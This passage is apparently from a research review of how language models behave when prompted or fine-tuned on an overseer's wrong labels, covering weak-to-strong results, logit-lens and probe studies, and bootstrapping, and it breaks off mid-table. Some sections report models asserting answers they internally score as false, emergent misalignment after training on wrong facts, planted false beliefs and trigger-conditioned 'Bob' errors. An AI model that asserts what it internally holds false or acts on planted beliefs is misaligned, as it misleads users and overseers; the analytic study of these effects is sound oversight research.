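Burns and colleagues suspect that their tasks made prompting look too good. Pretraining had probably exposed their models to many of the tasks, at least indirectly. For example, the training text very likely contained simple science questions like the ones in their test. They conjecture that this exposure helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompting may work especially well on tasks similar to those in pretraining. An overseer of a superhuman model might need answers that no person has written down, and prompting with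 a few examples might not elicit them.

They did not test this conjecture, but they showed that weak labels can work where prompting is impossible. They used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to label pictures for newer vision models that had been pretrained on images without any labels. The newer models became much more accurate than AlexNet.

### Solutions from a weaker model

The gap between the routes can be much larger on reasoning tasks. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) had a weak model write solutions to maths problems. They prompted a strong model with four of these solutions, chosen at random, and separately fine-tuned the strong model on all the solutions. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and on OlympicArena, a much harder test.

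| | GSM8K | OlympicArena |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | Gemma-2b | Llama3-8b-instruct |
| Strong model | Llama2-70b | Llama3-70b |
| Weak model's own accuracy | 25.17 | 11.82 |
| Strong model with four weak solutions in the prompt | 56.48 | 8.63 |
| Strong model fine-tuned on all the weak solutions | 29.04 | 12.46 |

On GSM8K, prompting beat fine-tuning by 27 points. The strong model scored at most 18.35 percent without examples, and four solutions from a supervisor that is usually wrong tripled its accuracy. Fine-tuning on 7,000 of the supervisor's solutions left the strong model barely more accurate than the supervisor. Training on correct solutions brought it to about 72 percent. Fine-tuning on the supervisor's solutions closed about 8 percent of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and that ceiling, and prompting closed about two thirds.

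Wrong answers explain only part of this. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the strong model on only the weak model's solutions that reached the right answer, its score rose from 29.04 to 46.40, still 10 points below prompting with four unchecked solutions. The strong model had probably learned the weak model's poor reasoning as well as its wrong answers. The models in the previous section learned useful reasoning from solutions with wrong answers, but those solutions came from capable models.

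Fine-tuning on weak labels can leave a model less accurate than its supervisor, or less accurate than it was before fine-tuning. With Gemma-2b as supervisor on MATH, a set of competition problems, the fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model scored 10.0 percent, below its supervisor's 11.6. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned directly on weak labels answered truthfulness questions less accurately than the base model, and that worse labels lowered accuracy further. Relabelling the data with in-context learning before training largely prevented this loss.

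The OlympicArena result is the opposite, as Burns and colleagues' conjecture would predict. The test came out after Llama3-70b, so the model's training data is less likely to include similar problems. In early trials on GSM8K and MATH, by contrast, Yang and colleagues found that prompting elicited most of Llama3-70b's ability, while fine-tuning added little or did harm.

But OlympicArena had only 313 test questions, and fine-tuning answered just 12 more of them correctly than prompting did, 39 against 27. The supervisor had also changed to Llama3-8b-instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning on 6,020 of its answers may have taught Llama3-70b how to respond to such questions in a way that four examples in a prompt could not. The result is a reason to doubt that prompting always wins on reasoning tasks, but it is weak support for any particular explanation.

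### When learning the labels is a liability

In the flipped Navigate test described earlier, fine-tuning learned the reversed answers better than prompting did, which is an advantage only if the flip is intentional. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* used Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model and gave both routes access to the same examples, up to about 150.

With fewer than ten examples, fine-tuning scored higher only because the fine-tuned model was close to guessing. The prompted model worked out the route correctly and gave the ordinary answer, which the flipped scoring counted as wrong.

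On a task with two possible answers, a model's accuracy on the true labels is 100 percent minus its accuracy on the flipped labels. Suppose a fine-tuned model scores 85 percent on the flipped labels and a prompted model scores 40 percent. Fine-tuning is better if the user wants "yes" and "no" to swap meanings. But if the labels are flipped because an overseer mixed up the two answers, prompting is better, since the prompted model gives the right answer 60 percent of the time and the fine-tuned model 15 percent.

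The examples don't show which of these situations the model is in, but an instruction can. When the researchers added a line saying that all the answers were flipped, the fine-tuned model did significantly better on the flipped labels. But an overseer can't instruct the model to ignore a mistake that the overseer doesn't know about.

A prompted model that fails to learn flipped labels may be guessing rather than answering truthfully. Guessing would score about 50 percent against both the flipped labels and the true ones, so an experimenter has to score the same answers against the true labels too to tell the difference.

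### What else differed between the routes

Comparisons with correct labels show that the set-up can easily determine which route does better. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, found that studies favouring prompting had often compared a large prompted model with a small fine-tuned one, and in one case the prompted model was 500 times larger. They tested both routes on seven OPT models, ranging from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, with 16 examples each time.

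Mosbach and colleagues had models learn from RTE, an ordinary dataset for judging whether one sentence implies another. They then tested the models on HANS, a dataset for the same task designed to catch models that rely on shared words. For instance, "The judge near the actor smiled" contains all the words of "The actor smiled" but does not imply it. The table shows average accuracy on HANS.

| Prompted model | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuning's lead, in points |
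|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 125 million | −11 |
| 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 12 |
| 13 billion | 13 billion | 11 |
| 30 billion | 30 billion | −2 |

With models of equal size, fine-tuning was clearly ahead of prompting in two of these cases and slightly behind in one. The first row alone makes prompting look much better at avoiding a misleading shortcut, because comparing models of different sizes can produce a large difference in the wrong direction. Mosbach and colleagues used only correct labels, so their results don't show which route works better when labels are wrong.

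*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) is a useful test with real annotation errors, but it has the same problem. It corrected the labels of a dataset on whether texts were consistent. Prompted models such as GPT-4 generally scored higher on the corrected labels, while fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa, a much smaller model, did not. Where the original label was wrong, the right answer was "consistent" 58 percent of the time, but one DeBERTa model gave that answer only 36 percent of the time, nearly the same as its 35 percent where the original label was right. DeBERTa may well have learned the original annotators' tendency to answer "inconsistent". But the prompted models were different models, and they had no wrong labels to learn from because they had seen no examples.

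The number of examples can also determine which route does better. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* compared the routes on 23 difficult tasks with correct labels. With 30 examples, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 scored 57.1 percent when prompted and 52.8 percent when fine-tuned. With about 150 examples, it scored 56.6 percent when prompted and 69.7 percent when fine-tuned. If an experimenter prompts with four examples but fine-tunes on 7,000, any difference in how the routes handle wrong labels is mixed up with the effect of the number of examples.

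Giving both routes the same number of labels is not always the right comparison for someone deciding how to spend an overseer's time. The overseer might label five examples carefully for a prompt or 500 hurriedly for fine-tuning. Mallen and Belrose found that, when labelling costs money, fine-tuning sometimes did best with more labels, sometimes with better ones, and sometimes with a mixture. Which route does better could therefore depend on whether an experiment fixes the labels or the labelling budget.

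Tuning effort can matter as much as the labels. In the Gemma-2 study, using the same training settings for every task instead of choosing them for each lowered the 9-billion-parameter model's fine-tuned score with 150 examples from 69.7 to 60.2. With 30 examples, using LoRA instead of adjusting all the weights raised its score from 52.8 to 59.1, slightly ahead of prompting. Yang and colleagues raised Llama2-70b's GSM8K score from 56.48 to 64.06 by choosing the four weak solutions in the prompt more carefully.

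Wang and colleagues gave fine-tuning more help than prompting by searching for the best training settings on each dataset while using fixed prompt templates. Their templates also separated examples with spaces for the two GPT-2 models and with line breaks for GPT-J, so the format changed along with the model's size. When every label in the prompt was wrong, Min and colleagues measured a drop of nearly 10 points for GPT-J, while Wang and colleagues measured 17.9. The two groups used different datasets and prompts, and the difference between their measurements is larger than most of the gaps between fine-tuning and prompting in Wang and colleagues' GPT-J results.

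Choosing when to stop training can also bring in correct labels unnoticed. Mosbach and colleagues saved several versions of each model during fine-tuning. Even some of the smaller models did well on HANS when they picked the version with the best HANS score, but only the largest did when they picked the version that scored best on data like the training set. An overseer without correct answers could not use HANS scores to choose a version. Choosing this way may not take many correct answers, though. In Mosbach and colleagues' test with a 13-billion-parameter model, 50 examples were enough to identify the versions that generalised well.

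The task's familiarity may matter most. In one test, Gemma-2 27B had to track whether a running count in a string of 20 digits was odd or even. With 300 examples in its prompt, it got fewer than 2 percent of the strings completely right. After fine-tuning on about 100 examples, it got 100 percent right. But when the model translated Kurdish and Bemba into English, fine-tuning did slightly worse than prompting. The researchers suggest that the model was relying on translation skills from pretraining, which the extra training slightly degraded. Elicitation is closer to the translation case because it also draws on what the model already knows.

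### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would use one base model and give both routes the same examples with the same labels. It would repeat this for several set sizes, such as 5, 16 and 128, and draw several sets at each size so that one unlucky draw could not decide the result. To keep tuning effort equal, the experimenters would try one prompt format or ordering for each combination of learning rate and training length they tried in fine-tuning. They would choose settings without using the true labels. Choosing by agreement with the overseer's labels would favour settings that copy the errors, so they should also report results with settings fixed in advance.

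The tasks should be ones the model can do well by both routes with gold labels, so that wrong labels have room to lower accuracy on either route. Some tasks should also take a form the model is unlikely to have seen in pretraining, to test Burns and colleagues' conjecture. Each task would need at least two sets of wrong labels with the same accuracy, one with scattered errors and one with errors that follow a pattern, as in versions A and B. A set with every label flipped would show how readily each route learns a complete reversal.

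The results should include separate accuracy figures for the kinds of question the overseer gets wrong and for the rest. They should also include each route's GLER, which is the share of the benefit of correct examples that is lost when random labels replace the correct ones. Here, the overseer's labels should be used instead of random ones.

Both routes have the same zero-shot score because they use the same model. Suppose that score is 60 percent, and gold labels raise it to 90 with fine-tuning and 80 with prompting. If both routes score 75 with the overseer's labels, GLER is 0.5 for fine-tuning and 0.25 for prompting. Prompting is less sensitive to the errors, but an overseer who has only these labels would get equally accurate answers either way.

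## Does the correct answer survive inside the model?

The correct answer often survives in part. Wrong labels can change a model's answer while leaving enough information inside the model to recover the right one. An overseer without better labels might therefore get better answers by reading the model's internal state instead of its output. How much work this takes can vary widely. The model may have been about to give the right answer before it switched, or it may contain only information that a second classifier has to combine into an answer.

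### Reading an answer from a middle layer

A transformer language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*, and every layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix that turns it into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The *logit lens* applies this last step early, to the hidden state from a middle layer. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, write it as

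$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

where *h*ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, LayerNorm rescales it, and *W*ᵤ is the model's own output matrix. The result is the answer the model would give if it skipped all the later layers.

Suppose the correct answer is "True" and the hidden state has only two entries, the logits for "True" and "False", in that order. If the middle layer holds (2, 1), the lens gives "True" a probability of e²/(e² + e¹), or 73 percent. If later layers change the state to (1, 3), the probability of "True" in the model's output is only 12 percent.

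A linear probe reads the same hidden state as the logit lens, but with weights that a researcher fits on examples with known answers. This makes the probe more flexible and also more likely to mislead the researcher. As Halawi and colleagues point out, high logit-lens accuracy means that the answer lies along a direction the model itself reads from, and it implies that a probe would succeed too, though a probe may succeed even when the lens does not.

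Both methods only read the model's hidden states, so they can't show whether a part of the network causes an answer. To test that, researchers can set the part's output to zero or use *activation patching*, which copies in hidden states from another run.

### The critical layer

Halawi and colleagues tested misleading prompts on 14 classification datasets, with eight pretrained models and instruction-tuned versions of three of them. They permuted the labels, so that within a prompt every example of one class carried the same wrong label. On a two-label task, this is the same as flipping the labels. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones, 15 points lower with random labels, and 12 points lower when half the labels were correct.

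In the early layers, the logit lens gave about the same accuracy whether the demonstrations were right or wrong. The two accuracies then separated sharply at what Halawi and colleagues call the *critical layer*, which for GPT-J came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy rose with correct demonstrations and fell with wrong ones. Halawi and colleagues call this fall *overthinking*. Because of it, a model stopped partway can be more accurate than the complete model. The table shows average accuracy, adjusted for each model's general preference for some labels, with and without the late layers.

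| Model | Permuted labels, full model | Permuted labels, late layers removed | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

The best case is GPT-J, where removing everything after layer 16 raised accuracy with permuted labels by 10.3 points, 37 percent of the gap between permuted and correct labels, and lowered accuracy with correct labels by only 1.5 points. GPT-NeoX gained less than a point, with a standard error of about 1.5 on each figure. Llama 2 7B, which was trained on much more data for its size, did better on all 14 datasets when stopped at layer 19, so the effect isn't confined to undertrained models.

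Even GPT-J recovered only partly, still scoring 16 points lower on permuted prompts than on correct ones after its late layers were removed. The cut came at layer 16, after the critical layer, so some of the damage had already happened. Cutting earlier would avoid more of the damage but leave the model fewer layers to compute the answer.

The damage came mainly from the *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. When Halawi and colleagues removed only GPT-J's late heads, accuracy on permuted prompts was 47.6, almost the same as without the late layers. Removing only the other late components, which process each position separately, left it at 38.0. To find the heads responsible, they gave each one a score:

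$$\text{PM} = a_{\text{same}} - \frac{a_{\text{other}}}{L-1}$$

Here *a*same is the head's attention to labels on earlier examples of the same class as the new input, *a*other is its attention to labels on examples of other classes, and *L* is the number of possible labels. If a head on a three-label task puts 0.6 of its attention on the first group and 0.2 on the second, its score is 0.6 − 0.2/2, or 0.5. Such a head retrieves the labels that the prompt gave to similar examples. When those labels are wrong, it copies the error, and Halawi and colleagues call it a *false induction head*.

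Removing the five highest-scoring heads, about 1 percent of GPT-J's total, closed an average of 38.9 percent of the accuracy gap between permuted and correct prompts, with little loss on correct ones. Removing five random heads barely helped. The five heads were chosen using a single toy dataset about plants, sports and animals, so the same heads evidently matter in tasks as different as sentiment and paraphrase detection. When only half of the labels were wrong, which is closer to what a real overseer would produce, the removal closed just 15 percent of the gap.

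Halawi and colleagues also ran a test on film reviews in which they replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". Under wrong demonstrations, stopping early beat guessing when the labels were the ordinary words, but not when they were letters. This suggests that the middle layers were using what pretraining taught the model about the word "positive", which is the knowledge an overseer would want to elicit.

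The critical layer was nearly the same across datasets, so an overseer could find it once on questions with known answers, then use early stopping on tasks for which they have no correct labels.

### One label for every example

One-sided labels damage a prompted model in a different way, and can do so even when every label is correct. In the earlier case of screening for malicious code, if 99 percent of the examples are harmless, a prompt with eight randomly chosen examples will contain only "safe" labels about 92 percent of the time (0.99⁸).

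Liu tested how much this matters with six base models of up to 8 billion parameters. In the main task, the model read a short description, such as "barks, fetches sticks", and answered "dog" or "cat". All eight demonstrations were labeled "cat", and all the test descriptions were of dogs.

| Model | Accuracy with eight "cat" labels | Accuracy with balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 56% |
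| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 86% |

Liu calls this *fixation*. The zeros look worse than random guessing because Liu scored only the class that was missing from the labels. A model that always answers "cat" would score zero on dogs but 50 percent on an even mixture of cats and dogs. It would still be useless to an overseer who wants to catch the one malicious program. With four possible labels, accuracy on the missing class also fell to zero, from between 78 and 92 percent.

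Accuracy can collapse abruptly. Qwen3-8B still got 42 percent right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but none when all eight were. Some of the collapse is ordinary bias towards a frequent label. A standard correction for this bias raised Pythia-1B's accuracy from 0 to 60 percent on the animal task but had no effect on a task about negation.

Liu suggests a simple defence: end the prompt with one correctly labelled example of the other kind. In one test this raised accuracy from 0 to 100 percent, while putting the same example at the start of the prompt changed nothing. But the test items were again all dogs, and the last example was labelled "dog". A model that copied the most recent label would also have scored 100 percent, so the test does not show that the model went back to reading the descriptions.

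Liu then applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B. In layers 9 to 11, the lens favoured "dog" nearly 100 percent of the time with both one-sided and balanced labels. With one-sided labels, this fell to zero by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model encodes the right answer and later layers override it, much as Halawi and colleagues found.

This is weak evidence because every test item was a dog. A middle layer that always favoured "dog" would also score 100 percent, whatever the description. Comparing the two kinds of prompt does not rule this out, because the bias could be present in both. With balanced labels, the model ended at only 49 percent, so its late layers lost the supposed answer even when nothing in the prompt was misleading. Running the lens on cats as well would show whether the middle layers simply favour "dog".

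Liu's patching experiment on Pythia-1B is more convincing about where the override happens. Copying the attention outputs of three layers from a balanced prompt into the one-sided run raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the balanced prompt's 0.443. Patching only four heads restored 88 percent of the difference. But the restored answer came from the balanced prompt, so the experiment does not show that the one-sided run still contained it. Unlike in Halawi and colleagues' experiment, removing the heads most associated with "cat" did not help, apparently because several parts of the network do the same job.

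Another kind of intervention changes the model's hidden states while it processes misleading text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that false sentences earlier in a text make a model less likely to complete the next one correctly. The researchers computed the average hidden state for true statements and for false ones, then added a multiple of the difference between these averages to the model's hidden states. This generally made the correct completion more probable, even with the false sentences still in the text.

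### After training on wrong labels

Fine-tuning could be more destructive, because it also changes the weights that produce the middle layers. The most encouraging result comes from Mallen and colleagues, who fine-tuned "quirky" models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They fitted linear probes on prompts without "Bob", where the models answered correctly, and then applied them where the models answered wrongly. The best probe recovered 89 percent of the AUROC gap between the truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 percent on questions harder than those used to fit it. Probes on middle layers worked especially well. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated this experiment and describes the same split between prompts with and without "Bob".

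However, these models still had to answer correctly on every prompt without "Bob", so training preserved the correct computation along with the error. That requirement is absent when an overseer makes the same mistake in every context.

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a strong model on a weak model's labels, then measured how accurately a linear probe, fitted with gold labels, could read the right answer from the strong model's final activations. Averaged over several language tasks, a probe on the base model reached 72 percent accuracy, and a probe on the model fine-tuned on weak labels reached 78 percent. Fine-tuning directly on gold labels gave 82 percent. Training on flawed labels had therefore closed 60 percent of the gap between probing the base model and fine-tuning it on gold labels.

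So fine-tuning on the flawed labels made the correct answer easier to read from the model's final layer. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned model's own answers, which means that the model had learned to copy some errors in its output. Burns and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on weak labels first and then reading the model with a simple probe. But their own probe needed gold labels, and they did not show that an overseer could do as well without them.

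Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, varied the labels while holding the rest of the training fixed. The models judged whether a German text came from a person or an AI system. Each run fine-tuned the base model OLMo 2 7B on the same 20,000 conversations, and most runs added about 2,000 labelled judgements of news articles. One set had correct labels, another had random ones, and a third followed the stereotype that formal writing comes from AI, which was right half the time. The table gives the AUROC of the models' answers, converted from a related measure Laubrock reports. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and lower values mean the model tends to rank human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

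| Labels added in training | Newspaper texts | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Correct | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Stereotyped | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Random | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Training barely changed the probes' scores, which went from 0.99 to between 0.98 and 0.99 on newspaper texts and from 0.84 to between 0.82 and 0.85 on chats. It did change how the model turned the text into an answer. Training on correct labels for news even made the model's answers about chats worse than guessing, because it had learned to rely on the features that mark AI-written news, and different features mark AI-written chats.

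The model was already guessing here, so the wrong labels could do little damage. The training was also light, with small adjustments to the weights and one pass through the data. The study supports the view that a couple of thousand wrong labels leave a model's reading of a text intact, but it doesn't show what prolonged training on them would do.

### Stating what the model still scores as false

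Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained much harder against the truth in *Knowingly Wrong*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, which they sorted into five levels of wrongness. Every answer in a training set was wrong, except in the control sets. An answer at the lowest level places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one at the highest level has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

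The fine-tuned models gave answers to new questions in the same subject that were about as wrong as the ones they were trained on. But when given a true and a false answer as multiple-choice options, they still assigned more probability to the true one. A linear probe for truthfulness gave results between these two. The further the training answers were from the truth, the worse the probe was at telling answers of that kind from true ones.

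Villegas-Suarez and colleagues interpret the disagreement as a sign that the model asserts what it does not believe. A simpler explanation for part of it is that the training may not have carried over to a different format, since multiple-choice probabilities are an output like any other and the models had trained on written answers, never on multiple-choice questions. Either way, an overseer could have got better answers from the damaged model by changing the form of the question.

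The training also caused *emergent misalignment*, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on something narrow. Earlier studies mostly produced it with harmful material such as bad medical advice, but here wrong arithmetic was enough. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated open-ended questions rose from 4 percent after training on mildly wrong mathematics to over 60 percent after training on the most absurd, with little loss of general ability. In all four subjects, misalignment rose with the base model's disbelief in the training answers.

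Absurd answers differ from mild ones in more than credibility, so the researchers also changed single facts. They chose 12 recent events whose true outcome the model strongly favoured, and wrote two false training sets for each. To produce the "instructed" set, they told a model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the "immersive" set, they described a world in which the outcome had happened, with its consequences. They removed those instructions before training. They then measured how much belief in the truth survived:

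$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\text{mean score of true statements} - \text{mean score of false ones}}{\text{spread of scores on unrelated text}}$$

The scores come from the truthfulness probe. A score well above zero means the true version still stands out, and a score below zero means the false version has replaced it.

After training on the instructed sets, models with more surviving belief gave more misaligned answers, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The immersive version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts and mostly pushed surviving belief below zero. Two filters for harmful content flagged at most 2.2 percent of any false dataset, so screening the data would not have given a warning.

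If this is right, the correct answer survives best in the most misaligned models, which is bad for an overseer. But the probe results from the two experiments are hard to reconcile. In the first, misalignment was highest where the probe had shifted most towards the falsehood, but in the second it was highest where the probe had shifted least. The two framings also differed in wording, which could itself have affected behaviour. Twelve facts and a correlation are not enough to establish that the inconsistency causes the misalignment.

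The worst figures also come from data that no honest overseer would produce. Every answer in the training sets was wrong. At the mildest level of error, which includes slips such as answering 110 instead of 108, misalignment was 4 percent. An overseer who gets 30 percent of labels wrong, mostly in plausible ways, is much closer to that level. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested only Qwen and Gemma models and trained them with LoRA instead of adjusting all the weights.

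### What a probe can and can't show

Researchers train a probe on correct answers, so the probe may learn to compute some of them itself instead of reading them from the model. Suppose that a model's activations record both numbers in the sum 23 + 45 but that the model never adds them. A linear probe can still output 68 by giving each number a weight of 1 and adding them itself.

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes could often predict the first digit of the correct sum when the model's own answer was wrong. If the probes were adding the numbers themselves, they should have predicted the correct sum about as well as they predicted the numbers. The researchers lean towards the view that the model holds the answer, but conclude that the evidence does not fully establish a clean representation of it.

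Laubrock's authorship test illustrates the same risk. Classifiers that used only word counts, without a language model, separated the texts at least as well as the probes did. The information was already in the text, so its survival after fine-tuning is weak evidence of what the model had understood.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes one safeguard, a control task, in which the researcher shuffles the labels and fits the probe again. If the probe still does well, it must be memorising. This test detects a probe that is too powerful for its data, but not one that has learned a real pattern other than the one the researcher is looking for.

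In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. In four of the five, probes could tell the two versions' activations apart perfectly within the first three layers. But fine-tuning with LoRA left an almost perfectly detectable trace whatever the data contained, and the direction that separated the versions performed near chance when she paraphrased the questions. Such a probe can show that training changed the activations, but Zolfaghari does not claim that the models trained on wrong answers still knew the right ones.

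The most serious weakness for an overseer appears in Laubrock's test of simple geography, which used statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Two base models judged these statements poorly, and one, Apertus, tended to rank false ones above true ones, with an AUROC of 0.27. A probe fitted on the negated statements separated true from false perfectly in both models. But a probe fitted on ordinary statements, without the "not", scored 0.16 to 0.18 on the negated ones, because it had learned to detect whether the city is in the country, regardless of the negation.

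An overseer who can label only the easy statements would have built the second probe, which would have been confidently wrong on the hard ones. The truth was decodable in both cases, but only by someone who already had the answers. Methods that look for truth without labels have a similar problem, because a model contains other consistent patterns that they could find instead.

### Deleting a prompt and undoing training

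In-context learning and fine-tuning differ most clearly in how easily an overseer can undo a mistake. The overseer can delete a bad demonstration from the prompt, but an error learned in fine-tuning carries over into every later conversation. Restoring saved weights or removing a LoRA adapter gets rid of the error, but also discards whatever the model learned from the good labels.

In the simplified model of misconceptions used earlier, retraining on correct labels takes longer than the training it reverses. About 31 steps on wrong labels lowered a model's confidence in the truth from 90 percent to 50. By the same equation, raising it back to 90 percent takes about 100 steps on correct labels. Each step is proportional to the gap between the model's confidence and the label, so the steps are large when wrong labels contradict a confident belief and shrink as correct labels restore it.

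In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared prompting and training as ways to plant a false belief in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They used 24 false claims of varying plausibility, such as the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F. For prompting, they used the most persuasive of 20 prompts. For training, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true.

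Both methods got the model to use the claim in practical tasks such as writing code for an oven. But when another model argued against the claim, or when the instructions told the model to reason from first principles, the prompted model often dropped it, while the trained model usually defended it. Linear probes showed a similar difference. Claims given in prompts looked unlike statements the model already treated as true, whereas trained claims often looked just like them.

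Some knowledge also survived training. Planted beliefs that contradict basic science stayed fragile and left recognisable traces inside the model. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. A popular misconception is more plausible than a new law of gravity, so a model would probably adopt an overseer's mistakes more firmly. However, Slocum and colleagues planted the beliefs with documents instead of labelled examples, and 40,000 documents about one claim are far more than an overseer's occasional errors.

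In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) used both methods to teach Llama3-8B an artificial task, sorting pairs of numbers into two classes with the meaningless names "Baz" and "Rud". Both methods used the same labelled examples in the same order. With 200 examples per class, they were about equally accurate, but the model's hidden states were very different. With in-context learning, the hidden states varied from one input to the next. After fine-tuning, they had collapsed by the middle layers into two opposite clusters, one for each label. LoRA reduced the collapse but did not prevent it, and Qwen3-8B behaved similarly.

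A collapse like this could erase the distinction an overseer needs between true statements and misconceptions. If the labels put a misconception and a true statement in the same class, the fine-tuned model may represent them almost identically. This remains a prediction, because Confavreux and colleagues used only correct labels. It also seems to conflict with Burns and colleagues' finding that weak labels made the truth easier to read from the model. Both could be true if the weak labels were mostly right, since fine-tuning would then have organised the model's representations around a pattern close to the truth.

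### Theory about which features survive

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study the question in a simplified network with two layers. Each skill *k* corresponds to one direction θₖ, and pretraining has given the network a group of neurons for each skill, roughly pointing the right way. A weak model that specialises in one skill then supervises the network. They prove that the network learns that skill, and that for every neuron belonging to another skill

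$$\text{alignment after} \ge \text{alignment before} - \tilde{O}\left(\text{overlap} + \tilde{\varepsilon} + \frac{\chi_k}{\sqrt{s}}\right)$$

Alignment is the cosine between the neuron's weights and its skill's direction, so 1 is perfect. The *overlap* measures how far the neuron already pointed into the trained skill's part of the network's input space. The second term, ε̃, is the accuracy to which the trained skill is learned, and the weak model's error limits how small it can be. The third term comes from the randomness of training. It is smaller when each skill has more dimensions (*s*) and when the other skill has more neurons than the trained one. Õ leaves out constants and slowly growing factors.

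In practice, the overlap term means that training on one subject should do little damage to knowledge the network stores separately, and more to knowledge that shares its features. Awano and Suzuki prove that ordinary fine-tuning makes the network forget skills whose directions resemble that of the trained skill. Their weak-to-strong procedure avoids this. Unlike the ordinary procedure in their comparison, it draws its training inputs almost entirely from the relevant subject and transforms the labels before using them. These choices, rather than the supervisor's weakness, seem to explain the protection.

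The proof also assumes that the weak model is nearly right about its own skill. It therefore doesn't cover an overseer who labels every misconception as true, because that overseer's errors fall on the trained skill itself. The experiments use only synthetic data.

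## Can a model be elicited with no correct labels at all?

A model can often be elicited without correct labels if it can already do the task. A base model can label its own examples, and those labels work nearly as well as gold ones in a prompt or a small fine-tuning set. Gold labels work better when there are enough of them to teach the model something it doesn't know.

These methods still need a person to choose the questions, the permitted answers and the wording of the prompt, and usually to supply a few rules about which answers contradict each other. But nobody has to judge which answers are correct, so the labels can contain the model's mistakes but not an overseer's.

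### Random labels

The simplest method is to fill the prompt with randomly labelled examples. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested it on three datasets that Wen and colleagues had used. In GSM8K, the model judges whether a proposed solution to a maths problem is right. In TruthfulQA, it judges whether an answer to a question that invites a misconception is true, and in Alpaca, it judges which of two replies to a user is more helpful and harmless. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and the 70B version for the other two.

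With two randomly labelled demonstrations, the models recovered 53 to 93 percent of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and the accuracy of many-shot prompting with gold labels. On Alpaca, one randomly labelled demonstration brought accuracy within a point of the gold-label result. On GSM8K, four raised accuracy by about 10 points, to 61 percent, and adding more didn't help, while 16 demonstrations with gold labels reached about 68 percent. This fits Min and colleagues' view that much of a demonstration's value doesn't come from its label, but the last seven points on GSM8K depended on knowing which solutions were right.

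On the task of guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, random labels pushed accuracy well below the zero-shot score of about 75 percent. Even many gold examples raised accuracy only to about 78 percent. The range of 53 to 93 percent excludes this task because its recovered share would be negative.

The 75 percent also matters for using this task to test superhuman ability. Human annotators got 60 percent, so a plain question was enough to get most of the model's advantage over them. Wen and colleagues had measured a zero-shot accuracy of only about 65 percent. Shrivastava and colleagues don't know why the figures differ, but they found a flaw in the original prompts that may have contributed. The prompts ended in a space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number instead of a word. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly for zero-shot prompts and more for random-label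 prompts.

### Bootstrapping

*Bootstrapping* takes the model's predictions from one round and uses them as the labels in the next round's prompt. Liu, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-to-Strong Generalization*, tried an early version on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B:

1. Write a prompt with randomly labelled examples.
2. Use it to label a training set, and record how confident the model is in each answer.
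3. Keep the most confident examples, with equal numbers for each label.
4. Put them in a new prompt and repeat, usually for four rounds.

For maths problems, which have no fixed list of labels, the first prompt contained worked solutions with their steps out of order. The model then wrote ten solutions to each problem, and its confidence in an answer was the share of solutions that agreed on it. The table shows Llama 3 8B's results, as macro-F1 with 16 demonstrations for the classification tasks and as accuracy for maths.

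| Prompt | 17 ordinary classification tasks | 2 tasks with 28 and 77 labels | 2 maths tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 40.7 | 21.4 | 53.5 |
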